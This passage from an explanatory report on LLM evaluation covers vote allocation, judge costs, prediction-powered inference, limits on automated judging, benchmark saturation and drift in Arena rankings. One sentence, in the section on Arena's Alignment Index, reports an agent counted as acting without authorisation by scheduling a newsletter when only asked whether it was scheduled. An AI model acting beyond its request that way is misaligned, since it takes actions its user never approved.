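Lee's main theoretical result is that concentrating scarce votes on the most revealing prompts rarely helps. Suppose prompts come in several types, such as code, stories and facts, and type i has margin δᵢ and gets Nᵢ votes. The evidence of a difference is then roughly proportional to the sum of Nᵢ × δᵢ². An evaluator who knows that the models differ only on code should use every vote on code, but moving votes around gains nothing if the models differ equally on every type. Lee proves that an evaluator who must guard against the worst case can do no better, apart from a constant factor, than to give each type votes in proportion to how common it is, because any type that gets fewer could be the one where the models differ.

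Lee also tested a two-stage method that uses a few votes on every type and then concentrates on the types with the largest apparent margins. In a replay of real votes, it didn't improve average detection on Arena and sometimes made it worse. On MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Two equal models would produce a false alarm 5% of the time, so both figures are very low.

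Even when the two-stage method works, its result may not reflect which model people prefer overall. If A is better at code and B is better at stories by the same amount, people have no overall preference, but concentrating on code will make A the clear winner.

Choosing which models to compare is more promising. In simulations, Arena's active sampling cut the votes needed to estimate win rates by about a third. An evaluator can also stop testing models that are clearly behind. But annotators may become stricter as the weak models drop out and the answers they see get better, a risk that *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out.

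### What human judgments cost

Zheng and colleagues paid about $1 per human judgment in 2023. In the same year, *JudgeLM* (2023) spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, or 4 cents each. Automated judges have since become far cheaper. In the JudgeArena tests, Gemma 4 31B cost $0.25 per thousand judgments. The table applies these prices to the three cases above.

| Difference to detect | Judgments | People (2023 price) | GPT-4 (2023 price) | Gemma 4 31B (2026 price) |
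|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% win rate | 730 | $730 | $29 | $0.18 |
| 15 Arena points | 5,600 | $5,600 | $224 | $1.40 |
| 2 Arena points | 317,000 | $317,000 | $12,680 | $79 |

The last two columns show the cost of finding out what the judge prefers, which may not be what people prefer. The human price of $1 a judgment is also low. LMSYS's graduate students spent three to five minutes per battle rechecking votes, and at that pace it comes to $12 to $20 an hour. A doctor or lawyer would charge far more.

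Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid, but collecting their votes takes time. In early 2024 the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for more than 50 models. If every visitor had voted on the same pair, collecting 5,600 votes would have taken three to six days, and 317,000 would have taken five to ten months. One paid grader would need more than nine working weeks to make 5,600 judgments at four minutes each. Automated judges are much faster. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical evaluation in which they took 96% less time than human experts.

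Experts may also be unavailable at any price the evaluator can pay. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business executives' decisions, notes that adding newer models gets harder over time because the researchers lose access to the original experts. New experts would give somewhat different ratings, so a fair comparison would mean repeating the whole study.

Languages that are rare on Chatbot Arena also get too few votes to separate closely matched models. In January 2024, even Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese each made up less than 2% of conversations. A language with 1% of the 240,000 votes would have had 2,400, or about 96 for each of 50 models, since each vote compares two models. That is enough to detect a win rate of about 67% against typical opponents, but not one much lower. Automated judges can't be relied on to make up for the missing votes, since JudgeArena's judges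 were not clearly better than chance in three of the languages tested.

Rankings for specialised subjects have the same difficulty today. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, cite Arena's mathematics ranking of October 2026, where the top model could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few votes

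An evaluator can combine cheap automated verdicts with a smaller number of human ones. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, measures the automated judge's average error on a sample that people have also judged, then subtracts that error from the judge's result on a much larger sample.

Suppose a judge compares models A and B in 10,000 battles and prefers A in 58% of them. To check the judge, the evaluator takes another 500 battles at random from the same source and asks both people and the judge for a verdict:

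| | People prefer A | People prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers A | 235 | 50 | 285 |
| Judge prefers B | 25 | 190 | 215 |
| Total | 260 | 240 | 500 |

In this sample the judge prefers A 57% of the time and people prefer A 52% of the time, so the judge overrates A by 5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is:

58% − (57% − 52%) = 53%

The evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge overrates A. If the judge favors long answers and A writes them, the resulting bias affects both samples equally, and the subtraction removes it on average.

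The correction adds some uncertainty of its own, because 500 battles give only an estimate of the judge's error. With N battles judged only by the model and n judged by both, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of (judge − human) / n

In the example, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for the 500 human votes alone and 1.8 for the corrected estimate. The evaluator would have needed about 780 human votes to get that precision without the judge.

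A worse judge can make the estimate less precise. In the example, the judge and the people agree on 85% of battles. For evenly matched models, GPT-4 agreed with MT-Bench's experts on only about 70%. With that much disagreement, the standard error of the corrected estimate would rise to 2.5 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

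estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the large sample − judge's share in the shared sample)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 52.7% and makes the 500 votes as precise as about 940 votes without the judge. At 70% agreement, the best weight is about 0.38, and the 500 votes are as precise as about 590.

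If the supply of automated verdicts is unlimited, each human label is worth this many:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and calls a judge too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2. In the example, ρ² is 0.49 at 85% agreement and 0.16 at 70%.

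Arawjo also warns researchers not to report that a judge agrees closely with people and then run ordinary statistical tests on its raw scores. In simulations with numerical scores, false alarms were often most common when agreement was almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error gives very narrow intervals, so even a small bias looks like a real difference.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another correction, based on how often the judge is right in each direction. In the example, the judge agrees with 90.4% of the human votes for A and 79.2% of those for B. The estimate is then:

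(0.58 + 0.792 − 1) / (0.904 + 0.792 − 1) = 53.4%

The denominator approaches zero as the judge approaches random guessing, so this method needs far more human labels if the judge is poor.

A simpler method works almost as well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted items into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the labels. The judge's scores made the sample more representative but were not used to calculate the estimate. Adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by 1.00% to 5.27% in their main tests, which included Chatbot Arena votes. Using early labels to decide where to collect later ones improved the results for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight tests on preference data.

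### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased method of correcting its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 labels still needs at least 500, however many automated verdicts are available.

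Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 100 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then wrong, so ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If the judge catches only 50 of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 50 correct ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and each label is worth about 1.25. When the model and judge are equally accurate, the best case approaches 2 as their accuracy rises but never exceeds it.

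The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Every answer is scored as simply good or bad.
- The evaluator chooses the answers for human labelling uniformly at random.
- The judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model gives a good answer.
- The evaluator assumes nothing about how the judge's errors on one model relate to its errors on another.

Dorner and colleagues partly relaxed the first assumption. If the judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition on accuracy.

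The third assumption usually fails for close Arena battles. A model's score there is its win rate, which might be 52%, and a judge that agrees with people 70% of the time exceeds that score. But the formula for the value of a label still applies. For two equally matched models and a judge with no overall bias, ρ is 2 × agreement − 1, so the judge would have to agree with people on more than 85% of decisive votes to double the value of each human vote. At 70% agreement, each human vote is worth about 1.19 votes without the judge, and a 15-point gap still takes about 4,700 human votes instead of 5,600. Newer judges are not necessarily much better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched 68.34% of human preferences on data from LMArena.

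The savings in practice have been modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which using GPT-4 as a judge could reduce the human judgments needed for each MT-Bench model. It came close to two in some cases but never reached it. In their main tests on MMLU, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* reports that Ahmed and colleagues found language models could replace 9% to 33% of manual annotation in software engineering.

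The limit also applies to a panel of judges if its members make similar mistakes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label items that many people had also labelled. The panel predicted the split of human labels about as accurately as asking 2.3 to 3.8 people per item would. They estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would match at most 4.0 people per item.

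The most direct way around the limit is to use tasks that are much easier to judge than to do. The limit rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, and to twenty if it makes a tenth as many. Checking whether a program passes its tests may be much easier than writing the program, but deciding which of two good essays people will prefer probably isn't much easier than writing one. Dorner and colleagues also mention specialised judges, which may be more accurate where there is plenty of training data.

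Another way is to choose which items people label, since the theorem covers only uniform sampling. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that decides during the evaluation which items to send to people. It needed the fewest human labels of the methods tested, even with deliberately biased judges. Because the choice of items is partly random, a bad judge makes the method less efficient but doesn't invalidate its results. Dorner and colleagues are less hopeful about sampling separately from groups of similar items. In their tests on leading models, adding a judge to that kind of sampling still rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

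Sargent and colleagues developed a method for combining human votes with automated verdicts on sites like Arena, which choose pairs as votes come in. In simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Part of the saving came from showing expensive models less often, so the figure doesn't measure the reduction in human labels. They also proved that a site can't phase out human votes on a pair entirely. People's preferences are partly unpredictable, so if the share of votes going to a pair shrinks towards zero, the estimate of its win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate, even with unlimited automated verdicts.

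## How time and updating change what results show

A comparison describes only the period in which people voted, even if it has many votes. A model whose Arena score falls from 1,480 to 1,450 from one year to the next has not necessarily become worse. Five things can change between two readings of a benchmark: the questions, the tested model, the other models in the pool, the human raters, and the judge model. MT-Bench and Arena differ in which of these can change.

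| What can change | MT-Bench | Arena's text ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | No, all 80 stay the same | Yes, every day |
| Tested model | Yes, if one name covers several versions | Yes, for the same reason |
| Other models | Yes, but they don't affect single-answer scores | Yes, and they can affect every score |
| Human raters | None | Yes |
| Judge model | Yes, if someone replaces GPT-4 | None |

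A tested model can change while its name stays the same. In March 2026, Arena added a date to the name of an older version of an image model, grok-imagine-image, and gave the plain name to the latest version. The scores listed under grok-imagine-image before and after the switch therefore belong to different models. Frozen models don't change in this way, so they are useful for measuring the other four kinds of change.

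### A fixed test ages

MT-Bench gives every model the same questions, so two models tested a year apart face the same task. But its scale ends at 10, and in 2023 GPT-4 already scored 8.99, while GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. A perfect model would beat GPT-4 by 1.01 points, less than GPT-4's 1.05-point lead over GPT-3.5. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that strong models all score close to the maximum and their scores no longer show how far apart they are. The judge, GPT-4, adds to the problem because it may give a 10 to any answer in which it finds no fault, so a good answer and an excellent one beyond GPT-4's own ability can get the same rating.

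High scores can also come from contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Zheng and colleagues published all 80 questions, along with some 3,000 expert votes, so a developer who collects text from the web may include them by accident. Because there are so few questions, knowing even a handful can noticeably raise a model's score. If a model has learned good answers to eight of them, and this raises its rating on each of those 16 turns by 3 points, its MT-Bench score rises by 0.3, almost a third of the gap between GPT-4's score and the maximum. One way to check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model's score drops more than its rivals' scores do.

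The judge can change too. Suppose GPT-4 gave an older model 9.0, and a newer judge that is half a point stricter gives a better model 8.8. The better model then appears worse. If someone saved the older model's answers, the new judge can regrade them at 8.5, which restores the right order and takes only 160 judgments per model. Pairwise comparisons are less affected, because a judge that is equally strict with both answers still picks the same one. But judges also differ in which models they score higher, as Gemini 2.5's very different win rates under two Arena-Hard judges show, and adding a constant to the scores can't correct for that.

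According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, on 17 November 2026 Arena replaced the judge in its Alignment Index for agents with LLM judges from several companies, and the index now counts a failure only if most of them agree. Measured failure rates rose for most models, while the order of the models stayed broadly the same. Other changes may also have contributed to the rise, because Arena began reviewing every sampled session in full and tightened its criteria. For example, it now counts an agent as having acted without authorisation if the agent schedules a newsletter when the user only asked whether it was scheduled. Someone who compared a model's October failure rate with its December one would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had become less trustworthy.

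### Renewing the questions

UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* describes a test that deals with saturation and contamination by replacing all its questions every six months. Its makers also delay publishing the newest questions. The test has six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis, and every question has a definite right answer, so a program can mark the results without an LLM judge.

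Each release fixes its tasks and its scoring, as Epoch AI notes, so scores are directly comparable only within a release. Suppose model X gets 70% in the January release and model Y gets 66% in July. If the July questions are harder, Y may be the better model. Running X on the July questions allows a direct comparison. If X gets only 60% there, Y is six points ahead. Retesting X costs little if a program can mark the test, but X must still be available. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone who has saved a model's published weights can test it again years later.

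The same method would not work for most of what people ask on Arena, because a travel post or a wedding toast has no right answer to check. Arena-Hard, which has also had a second version, is closer to that kind of use. But its score is a win rate against one fixed opponent, so it saturates as models become much better than that opponent. A gain of 100 Arena points raises a 50% win rate to 64%, but a 95% win rate only to 97%.

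A stronger opponent solves this, but it also lowers every model's win rate. A model that won 95% against the old opponent might win only 50% against the new one. If a new edition changes the questions, the opponent and the judge together, that drop can't be traced to any one of them. Running a few older models in both editions gives an idea of the total effect. Changing one component at a time would show where the effect came from, but would require several extra rounds of judging.

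### What visitors ask

Visitors to Arena write new questions all the time, so it needs no schedule for updating them. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of English prompts fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. The paper's figures for the first and last months show a smaller drop, from 76% to 56.5%, so the larger drop is probably between the highest month and the lowest. The share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese ranking, but fell to 6.2% by January 2025. Mathematics, programming and longer conversations also became more common.

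Such a shift in the language mix can move a score even if no model changes. Suppose a model wins 60% of its English battles against an opponent and 45% of its battles in other languages, in both periods. With the April 2023 mix, it wins 56.4% overall, a lead of 45 Arena points. With the January 2025 mix, it wins 53.5%, a lead of 24 points.

New questions are valuable only if developers can't predict them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined 197,217 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that 7.3% of December's prompts appeared again word for word in January, or 9% with close paraphrases included. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* found that about a quarter of each day's prompts resembled a prompt from an earlier day. The two results are compatible because Arena used a much looser definition of similarity and compared each prompt with every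 earlier day in its data, which began in May 2024. Both found that most prompts are new, so memorised answers help far less on Arena than on MT-Bench.

Many of the repeats are greetings or well-known puzzles, such as whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Arena found that people ask these puzzles more often when a new model comes out, and the share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of an update to GPT-4o in August 2024. A model's first votes therefore come partly from people testing it with trick questions. Its score may change later just because more of the questions are ordinary ones.

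Changes to the website also affect scores. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that both receive the winning answer as context. LMArena (2025) reported that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two Gemini models did better when the previous answer came from another Gemini model, so part of the drop seems to come from continuing a conversation with another developer's model.

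The apparent mix of questions also depends on which model LMArena uses to sort prompts into categories. When it replaced Llama 3 70B with DeepSeek-V3, the share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell, mostly because the new model applied the label more strictly. A reader of the category figures could easily have thought that visitors had lost interest in such tasks.

### Retired models

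Arena also has to stop showing old models, because a visitor in 2026 gains little from a battle between two chatbots from 2023. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found in spring 2025 that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. It had retired about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source ones and 80% of closed ones. The complaint that so many models had been retired quietly was fair, and LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. According to Arena's April 2026 policy, a public list now records all of them. Arena may still retire a model if it is no longer available, if a newer one in the same series exists, or if several companies offer cheaper and better ones.

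Retiring a model can distort a ranking if visitors' questions change afterwards. The paper shows this with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two types of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles use mostly the first type, and the next 1,000 use mostly the second. In one version all four models compete throughout, and in the other D retires after the first 1,000 battles. Retiring D moves B and C up the final ranking and A and D down.

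For example, suppose that nine in ten battles in each half use that half's more common type of task, and that B and D never tie. B then wins 83% of its battles against D in the first half and 27% in the second. If D stays for both halves, B wins 55% overall, a lead of 35 Arena points. If D is retired after the first half, only the first-half battles count, and B leads by 275 points even though D would now usually beat it.

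Retiring one model can also raise or lower the ranks of those that remain. Suppose there are only three models, A, B and D. A and B are evenly matched on both types of task, and A beats D 60% of the time on either type. If D stays and every pair has equal weight, A ranks first with an average win rate of 55%, against 52.5% for B. If D retires, A's average stays at 55%, but B's rises to 66.5%, which puts B first.

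Equal weighting usually makes scores fairer and helps a model with few votes, but it doesn't prevent this. It also lets an old set of battles against a retired model count as much as a much larger set of recent ones.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* goes too far in treating the ranking without retirement as the true one. That ranking still has B slightly ahead of D, because it averages the old questions with the new, although D would win 73% of today's battles. Someone choosing a model now would get a better answer from the second half alone. Keeping D in the pool reduces the error, but using only recent votes would reduce it more, though it would also widen the confidence intervals. The simulated change is also extreme. Few real models go from losing 90% of their battles to winning 80% because visitors ask about something else. The simulation shows that retirement can change ranks, but not how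 much it has changed Arena's. LMArena's reply to the paper didn't address this argument.

In a second simulation, with seven models, the researchers restricted which pairs could be compared, and the resulting ranking put the lower four in the wrong order. This seems less of a risk on the real site, because Arena still counts old battles between retired and current models, which connect the two groups.

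### Harsher verdicts on the same models

Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but users may instead have changed how they judge it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to separate these explanations. They kept only battles between models that stayed fixed: 33 dated versions, such as gpt-4-0613, and 73 sets of published weights. They left out 23 names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to more than one version.

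They then compared later votes on each pair of models with earlier votes on the same pair, so the arrival of better models could not directly affect the result. The changes in the table are in percentage points per month.

| Verdict on the same pair | Average share | Monthly change, whole period | Monthly change, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 | −1.96 |
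| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model wins, among decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but those who picked a winner in 2024 chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. The rise in rejections is visible in the raw votes. Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. On average, the later votes came only about five months after the earlier ones.

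Across the whole site, the share barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, even though an average model from the last month would have been expected to score 78% against an average model from the first. People judged answers more harshly at about the same pace as the models improved.

The finding about the stronger model is firmer for 2024 than for 2023. The stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9 points in the first months of the data, when the site had few votes and few models, but was fairly steady from December 2023 onwards. For 2024, the 95% interval for the total change in that share extends about 2 points in either direction, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points. Changes in particular pairs can also cancel out in the overall share.

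### Did the voters change?

Harder questions, changes in how companies ran the models, or a redesigned website could also have caused more rejections. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on votes that should be less affected by each of these.

| Votes used | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 |
| The same, adjusted for language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
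| Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes between any two updates to the voting page | 1.03 |

All 28 versions of the analysis listed together show a rise, and it is clear in all but one, which used only common repeated prompts and had few votes. But several of the stricter tests put the rise closer to 1 point a month than to 1.71. That would still add 12 points in a year to a base of 17%.

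The researchers next asked whether the same people had become harsher or whether harsher people had joined. The public data identify voters by a code derived from their network address. Among 24,508 codes seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Among 1,292 codes with votes on the same pair of models more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points. Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. On the same pair, a first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote in May 2023. An office full of people may share one address, so these tests track individuals only approximately.

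People seem to have become stricter gradually, since seeing a strong model in one battle did not lead them to judge more harshly in the next. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people judge an answer against what they have come to expect from AI in general, so progress by one company makes another company's unchanged model look worse.

This is plausible. The evidence that verdicts became harsher is strong, but the evidence that voters' standards caused it is weaker because the data don't include the text of the prompts. The adjustment for difficulty relies on seven labels, such as whether a prompt requires specialist knowledge, and two prompts with the same labels can differ a great deal. People may also learn to ask harder questions as they gain experience, which would make a voter's verdicts harsher even if their standards didn't change. The best test would give some people stronger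 AI to use than others, then show them all saved pairs of answers to the same prompts, as the researchers propose. The cause matters less to someone reading a benchmark, since an unchanged model gets worse verdicts either way.

### Frozen models as a reference

If the drift affects all models alike, an evaluator can measure it on some models and subtract it from the results of others. Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes in one model's battles rises from 15% to 25% in six months. If the share rose by 9 points over the same months in battles between other frozen models, drift would account for 9 of the 10 points, and only the remaining point might reflect a decline in the model.

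Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 frozen models with many votes. Before the correction, 17 of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. To correct each model's trend, they estimated each month's drift from pairs that didn't include that model, so its own votes didn't affect the correction. The average trend fell to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so the correction works well on average but not perfectly for every model.

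If the true share rises from 17% to 22%, about 1,300 independent votes on the reference pairs in each of two periods give a 90% chance of detecting the change. The correction matters most for judgments with no direct comparison, such as a user's thumbs-up or a report that a task succeeded. Approval ratings from several years mix stricter and more lenient standards, so a developer who trains on them may want to give recent ratings more weight if the aim is to please current users.

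Arena adopted a related idea for agents on 18 November 2026. Its signals had compared each agent with the average of all agents, so an unchanged agent at +10 would fall to +4 if better agents joined and raised the average by 6 points. Releasebot reports that Arena now anchors these scores to a set of established models, so a stronger field no longer lowers them. Anchoring can also correct for stricter users, but only if the reference models stay in use. If approval falls by 5 points for everyone, an agent's 10-point lead over the reference models is unchanged when all are measured in the same month, but it shrinks to 5 points if the agent is compared with their old results.

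### Arena scores from different years

The text ranking is anchored to the open model Mixtral-8x7B, whose score is fixed at 1,114 points. LMArena wrote in 2025 that this makes scores from different periods comparable. It does keep the whole scale from drifting arbitrarily. LMSYS gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 1,152, while Chen and colleagues set the same model to 1,000 for their own calculations. These scores are on different scales, so the 152-point difference is not meaningful.

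Fixing one model's score as an anchor doesn't ensure that 1,500 points represents the same ability every year. Suppose visitors switch to long programming tasks, and Mixtral loses 30 points relative to every other model as a result. Because Mixtral's score is fixed at 1,114, every other model's score rises by 30, even though none of those models has improved.

The drift in verdicts can also change the score gaps between models. Suppose the stronger of two models wins two thirds of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly as much as it fell on frozen pairs during 2024. If "both are bad" counts as a tie, the stronger model's lead shrinks from 83 Arena points to 66, even though it still wins two thirds of decisive votes. A ranking that leaves out tied votes avoids this. Arena's changes to its filters, weights and sources of votes can also move scores.

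Two scores should therefore come from the same edition of the ranking. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points in the first week of September 2026, and on 22 November Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. These scores differ by 13 points, but it is better to compare Gemini's score with Claude's in the November ranking. Even those two scores rest partly on votes from different months, so direct battles between the two models in the same weeks would be better still.

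### How often to update

Frequent updates keep questions fresh and make it harder to train for the test, but they leave few votes for each edition. Suppose a voting site collects 120,000 decisive votes a year on 20 closely matched models and starts from zero with every edition. The table shows the smallest gap between two models that each edition would detect 90% of the time, using the same calculation that gave 107,000 votes for a 15-point gap.

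| New edition | Votes per edition | Smallest detectable gap | Greatest age of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 120,000 | 14 points | 12 months |
| Every six months | 60,000 | 20 points | 6 months |
| Every three months | 30,000 | 28 points | 3 months |
| Every month | 10,000 | 49 points | 1 month |

A monthly edition could not separate Arena's current top ten models, which are within 26 points of each other. A yearly edition could separate some of them, but developers would have months to prepare for its questions, and several generations of models might appear before the next edition. According to its changelog, Arena added 13 models to the text ranking in September 2026, and each needed its own votes.

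Arena keeps its old votes to avoid starting from zero and tries to shorten the wait for new models by showing them more often, as LMArena has explained. Its rankings therefore mix old and new evidence. In early September, Claude Opus 4.6 had a score of 1,498 ± 3 from 76,015 votes collected over about seven months, while the newly listed Claude Fable 5.1 had 1,504 ± 11 from 2,906 votes. Opus 4.6's score is more precise, though it partly reflects what people asked in the spring, and Fable 5.1's more current score could easily be several points off. No weighting of old and new votes gives both advantages at once, but Arena could publish a second ranking based on, say, the last three months of votes to show readers which models moved.

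Tests that a program can mark are easier to update, because a new edition needs new questions but no new votes, and every available model can take it on the first day. LiveBench can therefore start again twice a year. Tests that depend on human preference are better changed gradually, with a few frozen models kept in every edition so that each edition can be compared with the last. Open-weight models are the safest choice for this, since no company can withdraw every copy. To measure how much models have improved since 2024, an evaluator can compare an open-weight model from that year with a current model on today's questions, which is more reliable than subtracting a 2024 score from a current one.
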